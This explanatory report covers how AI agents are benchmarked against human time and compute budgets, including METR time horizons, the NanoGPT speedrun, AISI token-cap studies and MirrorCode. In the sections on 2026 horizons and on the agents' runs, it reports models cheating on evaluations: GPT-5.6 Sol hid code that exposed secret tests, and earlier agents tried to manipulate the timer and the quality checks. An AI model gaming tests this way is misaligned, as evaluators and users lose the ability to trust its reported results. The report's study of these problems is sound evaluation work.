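The human times contain two errors that work in opposite directions. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter, because the people who would have needed longest often gave up. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half the attempts succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to people, the human horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although the pay scheme covered up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure too low because the scheme also encouraged people to abandon hard tasks for easier ones.

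On the other hand, the participants had never seen the code. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new contractor than by an experienced maintainer. An agent that beats the contractor's time might still be much slower than the maintainer.

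Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly.

### Time horizons in 2026

By early 2026, models had become too capable for METR to measure them precisely. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the horizon, METR needs long tasks that the model usually fails. If there are few of these, one or two more successes can move the estimate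 by many hours.

The choice of statistical method also matters more in this range. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its calculations that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The problem is clearest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. For example, it hid code in intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In June, METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

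| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model delivers legitimate work, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have solved the task honestly. Leaving these runs out removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. The first figure is the most relevant for a user who wants usable results. METR relied partly on other evidence, including the long-term trend and benchmark results from OpenAI, to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

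METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Both articles relay other outlets' reporting, so these figures are less certain than METR's own.

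The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI show much shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks, and that the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. The benchmark figures can still be accurate for the tasks they cover, but those tasks have clear instructions and automatic tests, and they are only part of a researcher's work.

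### Human-equivalent time, expenditure horizon and saving

Benchmarks with continuous scores allow comparisons that don't reduce each task to a pass or a fail. Let *a*(*x*) be the agent's score after a budget of *x* and *p*(*x*) the person's. Let *p*⁻¹(*s*) be the budget a person needs to reach a score of *s*. METR describes three measures that use these curves:

- *Human-equivalent time* is the time a person would need to reach the agent's score: *p*⁻¹(*a*(*x*)).
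- The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget: the largest *x* for which *a*(*x*) ≥ *p*(*x*).
- The *human-relative saving* is the most budget an agent can save compared with a person who reaches the same score: the largest value of *p*⁻¹(*a*(*x*)) − *x*.

Suppose a person starts at 0 and gains 0.03 an hour on the task from the earlier example. They would need 16.7 hours to reach agent A's final score of 0.50 and 20 hours to reach agent B's 0.60.

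| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent time at hour 12 | 16.7 hours | 10 hours |
| Human-equivalent time at hour 24 | 16.7 hours | 20 hours |
| Expenditure horizon | 16.7 hours | 20 hours |
| Human-relative saving | 12.7 hours | 4 hours |

B has the longer horizon, but A saves far more time. A reaches 0.50 at hour 4, 12.7 hours before the person does at hour 16.7. B is at most 4 hours ahead of the person, at hours 6 and 16.

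The horizon also omits what happens before the last crossing. A stays ahead of the person from hour 1 until hour 16.7. B is ahead from hour 2 to 3.3, from hour 6 to 10 and from hour 16 to 20, so it leads for less than half of its 20-hour horizon.

The saving is more useful to someone who can use both an agent and a person. They could run A for four hours and then have the person continue from 0.50. This saves 12.7 hours only if the person can still gain 0.03 an hour from there. The person may progress more slowly if A has already found the easy improvements or written code that is hard to understand.

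If we measure the budget in dollars, B also saves more. At $150 an hour, the person needs $2,500 to reach 0.50 and $3,000 to reach 0.60. A reaches 0.50 for $80 and B reaches 0.60 for $32, so A saves $2,420 and B saves $2,968. The expenditure horizons would be at least $2,500 for A and $3,000 for B, but the recorded runs cost far less, so these figures assume that both scores stay flat long after the runs end.

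### What a 1% speedup costs on NanoGPT

In July 2026, METR applied the expenditure horizon to a real problem, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. To speed up training further, an agent has to find something that many skilled people have missed.

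No one recorded how long people had worked on these improvements, so METR estimated it. Two prolific contributors described their work on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. They estimated that this work took 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1% speedup. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort for all the records from the code changes and discussions, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the model's total was 37% lower than the contributors'. Correcting for this gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

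This estimate is rough and probably too low. It leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor mentioned spending on thinking and discussion across 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the contributors reported for the records themselves. If all six records needed this much extra time, a 1% speedup would cost about $4,700. The estimate also excludes the work of the researchers whose papers inspired some of the changes. GPU costs are left out as well, but each contributor used only about $3,000 to $4,000 of GPU time across all of their records.

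Each further 1% improvement cost about the same as the training time fell from three minutes to 1.5. METR can therefore draw the human curve as a straight line over this range, although it doubts that the trend would continue much beyond it.

### The agents' runs

METR ran six models on the program from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including model use and GPUs. The agents had 32 GPUs and could test their programs any number of times. METR told them to try ideas with a few measurements and confirm promising ones with eight measurements. The harness prompted them to continue when they tried to stop early.

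To prevent cheating, METR kept the timer and the quality test in files the agents couldn't edit. In earlier versions of the task, agents had tried to manipulate these measurements.

Much of the agents' apparent progress was noise, so METR re-ran every program with a claimed improvement, and the three best programs for every $500 spent, more than 40 times each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no gain in these re-runs, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

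Claude Opus 4.8 did best, reaching a final speedup of about 1.5% with a horizon of $3,300. At that spending, the agent had achieved a 1.3% speedup, the same as a person would have at $2,500 per 1%. GPT-5.5 reached about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. These gains are equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. Both horizons are very small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work in all the records, so METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in this contest.

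The agents might have done better with a more economical harness, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. METR expects that cheaper experiments would not change the horizons or the final speedups much, because the agents' curves flatten after early gains. This seems plausible for the speedups, but if the agents reached the same scores for less money, their curves could cross the human line at a different point, which would change the horizons.

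METR made only one run per model, which makes the ranking uncertain. The error bands around its curves show how much the timing of each program varies, but not how much a second run by the same model would differ. The gap between $3,300 and $2,300 could be luck. The difference between the two best models and those with no confirmed gain is more convincing, because the two best also found several distinct improvements.

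### Would the project accept the changes?

METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The maintainer estimated that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's faster method for loading training data, which saved about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 found the bottleneck by timing each training step. The maintainer also liked Opus 4.8's shorter training schedule, which gave a larger share of the steps to the final stage and saved about 0.6% to 0.8%. But he rejected a change by GPT-5.5 that stopped training part of the model once the model was close to the target quality. He considered the technique reasonable but too closely fitted to that target.

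Most of the accepted changes adjusted settings and would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by combining different values of the same few settings. An agent's improvement can therefore be real but less useful than a person's improvement of the same size.

The published horizons include speedups the maintainer rejected. If the acceptable share was constant throughout each run, counting only acceptable speedups would reduce the horizons to at most about $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,150 for GPT-5.5. The share probably varied, so these limits are rough.

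### When the human cost is a guess

METR recalculated the two best models' horizons for different human costs. The table also shows the speedup at each crossing, which is the horizon divided by the human cost of 1%.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
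| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

If people cost more than METR assumes, the horizons grow almost in proportion and the speedups hardly change. At a human cost of $4,700 per 1%, for example, Opus 4.8's horizon would be about $6,500. METR expects this because agents gain little after their early progress.

The horizons are much lower if human work is cheaper. With a human cost of $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead. With only two models, whose order changes in one of three cases, it is hard to establish METR's claim that the ranking is roughly preserved. The $14,400 figure also depends on an assumption about what the agent would have done with more money, because the run was limited to $10,000.

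The absolute horizons are therefore much less reliable than the agents' curves. If the curves are published, readers can add their own human line, for instance one based on their own team's wages and working speed.

### When progress comes in jumps

NanoGPT suits this method because people improved it in many small steps. When a problem takes months of work before a single breakthrough, the average human cost poorly predicts how much progress another $2,500 will bring.

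An agent's jumps can make its horizon unstable too. Suppose B reached 0.60 at hour 21 instead of hour 16. The person would already have 0.63 by then, so B's last lead would end at hour 10. This five-hour delay would cut B's horizon from 20 hours to 10. Its human-relative saving would still be 4 hours because of its earlier jump at hour 6. The horizon is also unstable if the two curves are almost parallel near the crossing, because a small error in either score moves the crossing a long way.

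### When the agent has seen the problem before

METR initially started some runs from a November 2024 NanoGPT program, but left them out of its main results. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from a later record. GPT-5.5 didn't mention any records, but it made changes very similar to those in several of them. An agent that remembers the next ten improvements will have a steep curve and a long horizon without discovering anything.

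Starting from the March 2026 program reduced this problem. When METR asked the models about later records, none could name any. A developer could still have trained its model on the contest itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they did.

A recent starting point can also make agents look worse, because earlier agents may already have found the improvements that agents are good at finding. The March program included at least one record produced by AI. METR compares this to picking apples, where one agent easily takes the low ones and a second agent with the same reach finds few left. For the same reason, running an agent twice doesn't necessarily double its gain. The ideal starting point is a program that no agent has worked on and whose later improvements the models have never seen. Such programs are becoming harder to find because people now use agents for much of this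 work.

Human participants in both RE-Bench and PaperBench could use AI tools, which also blurs the comparison because their curves partly reflect what a person and a model can do together. This is the right comparison for a company whose researchers already use such tools, but not for comparing agents with unaided people. METR's NanoGPT study doesn't test agents and people working together, and such teams could do better or worse than either alone.

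### When the agent leads at every budget

The expenditure horizon is useful only if people eventually overtake the agent. If an agent's score rises by 0.06 an hour and a person's by 0.03, the curves never cross while both are improving. The human-relative saving can still be calculated, but it grows with the score and depends on where the evaluator stops.

A better measure in this case is the *human-relative cost* of a fixed score *s*:

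human-relative cost = budget a person needs to reach *s* / budget the agent needs to reach *s*

In this example, the ratio is 2 at every score, so the agent is twice as fast as the person. When an agent's curve has a different shape from the person's, the ratio depends on the score. At a score of 0.30, A is 10 times as fast as the person and B is 1.7 times as fast. At 0.50, A is 4.2 times as fast and B is only slightly faster than the person.

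We can calculate this ratio only for scores that a person has reached. On AutoLab's attention task, for example, the expert reached 100 milliseconds and Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds. We don't know how long a person would need to reach 18 milliseconds, so we can't compare Opus 4.6 with people on results faster than the expert's.

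## Success rate against budget on pass-or-fail coding tasks

An evaluator can run an agent on many pass-or-fail coding tasks and plot the share it has solved by each budget. These curves are the main evidence in a debate over whether ordinary benchmark scores understate what agents can do.

### Counting the tasks solved so far

For a budget *b*, the height of the curve is

success rate(*b*) = number of tasks solved using at most *b* / number of tasks

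Suppose an agent makes one run on each of ten tasks, with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. It solves eight tasks, after 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5, 3, 6 and 9 million tokens. It gives up on the ninth after 0.5 million tokens and is still working on the tenth when the harness stops it at the cap. The table compares this cap with a cap of 1 million tokens, assuming the agent works the same way under both.

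| Cap | Solved | Gave up | Stopped by the cap | Tokens used in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7.0 million |
| 10 million | 8 | 1 | 1 | 31.5 million |

With the lower cap, a leaderboard would show a success rate of 40%. But the cap stopped the agent on five tasks, and with more tokens the agent might have solved none or all of them, so its success rate without a cap could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The higher cap narrows the range to between 80% and 90%.

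The higher cap produces more successes but takes more tokens per solved task. The average, including tokens used on failures, is 1.75 million with the lower cap and 3.9 million with the higher one.

A very tight cap can have the opposite effect. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), agents built simulations of electrical circuits. With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, one model passed 1 of 48 runs, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. Doubling the cap cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of 8 to 14.

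According to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents on computer-security tasks, budget comparisons are most credible when the results for the lower cap come from the same completed runs as those for the higher cap. The circuit study tested whether a lower stated limit changes how agents work by telling them they had 115,000 tokens while allowing them 230,000. These agents passed 4 of 4 runs, compared with 1 of 8 on the same two tasks when the 115,000-token limit was enforced. The stated limit therefore seems to have had little effect, though four runs is a small sample. In another test, however, an agent used notices about its remaining budget to stop in time.

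### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured such curves over a wide range of budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT models (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench, cover coding. The others cover mathematics, expert questions from many fields, and medical advice. All but the medical benchmark are pass/fail. The paper also uses AISI's earlier results on two sets of cyber tasks, with caps of 50 and 100 million tokens.

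Each model made ten runs per task. In five runs, the agent learned whether each submission was correct. In the other five, it learned only that its answer had been saved. The agent could submit up to 999 times, but the harness ended a run early if the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer. When the history grew too long, the harness replaced older parts of it with a summary.

The table shows the average gain between the largest budget usually allowed on each benchmark and AISI's cap. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

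| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

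McFadyen and colleagues conclude that success rates on the two coding benchmarks have little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. This seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is small mainly because the cap is only 1.4 times the usual budget. The success rate there was still rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as on FrontierMath. Both rates of increase are rough, since the usual budget for Terminal-Bench is an estimate and a single FrontierMath task changes the score by more than 8 points.

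How the runs ended supports this reading. When agents received feedback on Terminal-Bench, they solved the task in 65.8% of runs, got stuck on one answer in 21.0% and reached the cap in 13.2%. A higher cap could therefore have raised the success rate to at most 79%, unless it also helped the runs that got stuck. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs with feedback reached the cap, so more tokens alone could hardly have helped.

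The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because a run counts as solved if any of its submissions is correct. In runs without feedback, the agent may submit the right answer and then replace it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in these runs, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

Splitting the token budget among ten short runs, instead of using it all on one long run, raised the average success rate on Terminal-Bench from 65.7% to 72.0%, counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded. Opus 4.6, however, did better with one long run. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Each run apparently needs a large minimum budget before extra attempts help.

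### What the 25% gain means

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about this work, reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two coding benchmarks and about 22% on maths and academic tasks. The latter include Humanity's Last Exam, where the budget was capped at 5 million tokens. The post doesn't specify whether these improvements are in percentage points or relative to the earlier scores.

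The percentage gains are almost certainly relative. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain between 64,000 and 5 million tokens was only 11.9 points, so the models can't have gained 22 points over the last part of that range. On FrontierMath, the rise from 50.8% to 62.5% is 11.7 points, or 23% of the starting value. Scores on both coding benchmarks ended at about 66% or 67%, so a relative gain of 25% would be roughly 13 points.

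The post's 25% gain is measured from 1 million tokens, while the small gains in the table are measured from 7.3 and 16 million, so the results are compatible. HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens didn't help, since every model's curve had flattened by 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code.

### A time horizon of 2 or 14 hours

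The cap has a larger effect on AISI's cyber tasks, in which an agent must break into a system to find hidden text. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. The cap therefore also affects the time horizon, which AISI calculates at 80% success. For the most capable models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

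For models released over the past year, the fitted growth trend in the horizon was also about 60% steeper with the higher cap. If the horizon doubled every five months with the lower cap, for example, it would double about every three months with the higher one. An evaluator who keeps the same cap for years may therefore underestimate both how capable current models are and how fast models are improving.

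The 14-hour figure is probably less reliable than the 2-hour one. METR quotes a post in which AISI justifies the lower cap by saying that success rates are too high to calculate a horizon without it. For its newer estimates, AISI adds a statistical penalty to the fit. This helps keep the estimates finite when a model rarely fails, but with few failures they depend more on the method.

AISI also claims that newer models gain more from extra tokens. Its results support this for the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where the curves of newer models rise more steeply. The pattern is weak or absent on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that newer models can make use of larger budgets, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token.

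The evidence that newer models solve more tasks, and solve them more reliably, is stronger than the evidence that they use fewer tokens to do so. On all six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed task by task, newer models succeeded at least twice on a larger share of tasks, but they used fewer output tokens per solved task on only four. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

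### How many tokens an hour of human work requires

A success curve can rise gradually even if each task has a fairly sharp threshold, as in the ten-task example. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find a similar pattern in real evaluations. Overall success rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, while the tokens needed for any one task vary little on the same logarithmic scale. The shape of the curve therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains.

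AISI looked for a way to predict these thresholds from how long a task takes a person. It used 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and recorded the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one. The post describes the relationship as a power law:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^*p*

with *p* between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. It adds that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions.

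These examples don't fit the stated exponent. The table starts from an assumed 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task and counts a week as 40 working hours.

| Human time | AISI's example | Prediction with *p* = 0.7 | Prediction with *p* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | thousands | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 hour | millions | 88,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 week | billions | 1.2 million | 12 million |

If tokens increase a thousandfold at each step in the examples, *p* is log(1,000)/log(60) = 1.7 from a minute to an hour, and log(1,000)/log(40) = 1.9 from an hour to a week. Loose rounding doesn't remove the discrepancy, since *p* is still about 1.5 if the one-minute task takes 10,000 tokens and the week-long task only 1 billion.

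One possible explanation is that the exponent instead describes human time as a function of tokens. *Think Fast* (2026) reports such a relationship for reasoning tokens, where ten times the tokens correspond to about seven times the human time, an exponent of 0.85. In the other direction, ten times the human time corresponds to about 15 times the tokens, an exponent of 1.2. Reversing AISI's range in the same way would put *p* between 1.0 and 1.4, closer to the examples but still too low.

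The fitted exponent may also be too small because AISI's data includes a task only if some agent solved it within its budget, which leaves out long tasks that need more tokens. AISI has not yet published the work behind the estimate.

This difference affects the choice of cap. If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, an eight-hour task needs 8 million if *p* = 1.0 and 42 million if *p* = 1.8. For now, it's safer to check how many runs reach the cap than to calculate a cap from how long the task takes a human.

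### Weeks of work in MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, gives agents software projects that would take a person up to several months. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and use some of the tests. There are 25 programs, each with hundreds or thousands of tests, of which 34% are hidden on average. A solution counts only if it passes every test.

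Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect. But the benchmark requires passing every test, so the result is a failure and would count as 0 on a success curve that uses this rule.

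Epoch AI says many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. That budget would have stopped this run long before it had a working program. Another MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Even MirrorCode's current leaderboard, which allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, would have cut that run short. The original paper set no time limit and allowed 1 billion tokens on all but the largest programs. Epoch AI warns that scores from the two setups are not directly comparable, partly because their tasks also differ.

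When the benchmark was released, The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Some of the success may come from memorisation, because the original programs are open source and the models have probably seen their code in training. However, Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation for several programs that agents rebuilt, and did find signs of it for others that agents failed to rebuild.

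### Fifteen minutes on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench limits time instead of tokens, allowing from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues estimate from their own runs that agents use about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens within these limits. On shorter tasks, agents following the official rules therefore probably miss much of the 25% gain between 1 and 10 million tokens. A developer who lets an agent work for an hour may get better results than those on the leaderboard.

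A time limit also favors fast models. In 15 minutes, a model can produce at most 45,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 180,000 at 200 per second. The machine also affects the success rate. The six-point difference in Anthropic's hardware experiment is almost half of the estimated 13-point gain from ten times as many tokens.

AISI set budgets in tokens, but its harness also stopped any command that ran for more than 180 seconds, so a program that takes ten minutes to compile could have caused problems however many tokens the agent had left. AISI also allowed repeated submissions, while the Terminal-Bench leaderboard allows one. On average, success on Terminal-Bench rose by 10.4 points between the first submission and the last. Differences between AISI's scores and the leaderboard's may therefore reflect different rules as well as different budgets.

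### Should benchmarks publish the whole curve?

Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that evaluators should plot performance against compute. Brown worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, which improve their answers by thinking for longer. As results depend more on how much compute a model uses during a task, he says, a single score hides both what the model can do and trends that matter for safety. He also wants AI companies to account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the rules that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs.

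AISI's cyber results show why this could matter. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 8 hours. A model with a horizon of 2 hours at the lower cap and 14 hours at the higher one would need no extra safeguards if it were tested only at the lower cap, even though an attacker could pay for the larger budget.

Readers often can't tell which budget a score refers to. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published descriptions of evaluations on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

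A curve of success rate against budget adds little when performance has flattened, although an evaluator has to measure the curve at least once to know that it is flat. In one test of how well agents investigate attacks, *Beyond Success Rate* found that Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some competitors. Extra spending often went to more searches after an agent had already missed the crucial clue.

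A more serious concern is that developers can raise a score by spending more, without improving the agent. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made this point in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), before Brown's talk. They cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its accuracy rose from near 0 to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. They also compared elaborate agents with simple methods, such as trying again when a test failed, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple method was about as accurate as the best agent, and the most expensive agent cost over 50 times as much as that method.

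Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report cost alongside accuracy, even if they care only about which agent design is better. This supports Brown's proposal but is also a reason not to report the highest point of a curve as the main result. If one agent reaches 70% for $1 and another reaches 72% for $50, the second may have scored higher only because it made more attempts.

In AISI's study, repeated submissions helped most when agents learned whether their answers were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A user with a new question has no such feedback, so part of the high-budget score would not carry over to normal use. Feedback made less difference on Terminal-Bench, where repeated submissions added 12 points with it and 8 without.

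It also matters why agents use more tokens. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates agents that spend more on the same work from agents that take on larger tasks. He suggests measuring an agent's cost as a share of what a person would cost. Suppose a person costs $150 an hour and an older agent solves one-hour tasks for $3, or 2% of the human cost. Two newer agents solve ten-hour tasks:

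| Agent | Task length | Agent's cost | Human cost | Agent's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | 1 hour | $3 | $150 | 2% |
| First newer agent | 10 hours | $30 | $1,500 | 2% |
| Second newer agent | 10 hours | $600 | $1,500 | 40% |

The first newer agent uses more tokens only because its tasks are larger, and this kind of progress can continue without making agents less economical. The second gained by spending more per hour of human work. It can't repeat that gain, because another twentyfold increase in its relative cost would make it eight times as expensive as a person.

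Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, but his graphs use invented data. AISI's figures suggest a mixture. If successful runs at the time horizon use the whole token cap, raising the cap twentyfold, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, would let agents complete tasks seven times as long while using almost three times as much compute per hour of human work (about 3.6 million tokens, up from 1.25 million).

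In a reply to Greenblatt's post, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that at small budgets, agents can improve even faster with compute than Greenblatt assumes. From a chart, he estimates that some models' horizons grow with at least the fifth power of compute in this range, so doubling the budget would multiply the horizon by at least 32. The rise can be this steep when the smaller budget is barely enough for the agent to start, as in the circuit study.

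Greenblatt's measure requires knowing how long people take on each task, which is often uncertain. At $150 an hour, gotree would cost $12,000 if it took a person two weeks and $102,000 if it took 17 weeks. Opus 4.7's cost of $251 is therefore between 0.25% and 2% of the human cost.

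## What agents do between the first score and the last

A score curve shows when an agent gained or lost points, but not what it was doing. If the score stays flat from hour 5 to hour 9, the agent may have tried many new ideas, kept retrying the same one, or waited for a program that had crashed. To tell these apart, an evaluator can calculate *process measures*, which are numbers based on events during a run, such as the number of failed builds or the time the agent takes to repair a mistake.

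The data come from records that most harnesses can keep. Git stores successive versions of the code, called *commits*, and shows what the agent changed in each one. The harness's log contains the agent's commands and their output, including error messages. The verifier can score every commit during the run or afterwards.

### Three measures for one run

In *Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026), Li and colleagues calculated three process measures for seven models on AutoLab's 36 tasks. They told the agents to commit at every iteration and compared the verifier's scores for these commits.

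They use *solution framing* to judge how quickly an agent's ideas lead to a good solution. If *h*ᵢ is the best score among the first *i* commits, then

framing = (mean of *h*₁ to *h*₅ + mean of *h*₆ to *h*₁₀ + mean of *h*₁₁ to *h*₂₀) / 3

If a run has fewer than 20 commits, its final best-so-far score is repeated for the missing commits. Framing is therefore an area under the best-so-far curve, with commits as the budget and extra weight on the first ten.

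*Execution* is the average score of all commits after the starting version. A commit scores 0 if the program doesn't run or gives wrong results. Otherwise it scores 1 if the agent had no failed builds while preparing it, 0.85 after one failed build, 0.70 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.50 after four or more.

*Feedback control* combines two quantities:

retention = final score / highest score of any commit

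recovery = share of the lost score regained / number of commits this took

Recovery is an average over all score drops of more than 0.01. Extra tests between the commits can reduce it by up to half. Feedback control is the mean of retention and recovery, or retention alone if the score never dropped.

Suppose an agent starts from a program that scores 0 and writes five versions that score 0.40, 0.50, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. Two versions have one failed build each, and the agent submits the last version. If it commits all five, framing is (0.38 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.53. The drop to 0.30 takes two commits to repair, so recovery is 0.5 and feedback control is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A second agent does the same work but commits only the last version.

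| Measure | Commits all five versions | Commits only the last |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Execution | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Feedback control | 0.75 | 1 |

The second agent gets a lower execution score because both failed builds count against a single commit. Its feedback control score is perfect because no commit shows the drop.

### Two models with nearly the same score

Li and colleagues ran each model three times on each task, for a total of 756 runs, all in Claude Code. The table shows the final scores, averaged over the tasks.

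| Model | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 |

The gap in score between the best and worst models is 0.237 for the average run and 0.122 for the best of three. Li and colleagues conclude that current models differ more in reliability than in what they can achieve at their best. The scale somewhat exaggerates how much the gap narrows, because a model that already scores close to 1 can't gain much from extra attempts. The gap also doesn't narrow on the four GPU programming tasks, where it is about 0.4 by either measure.

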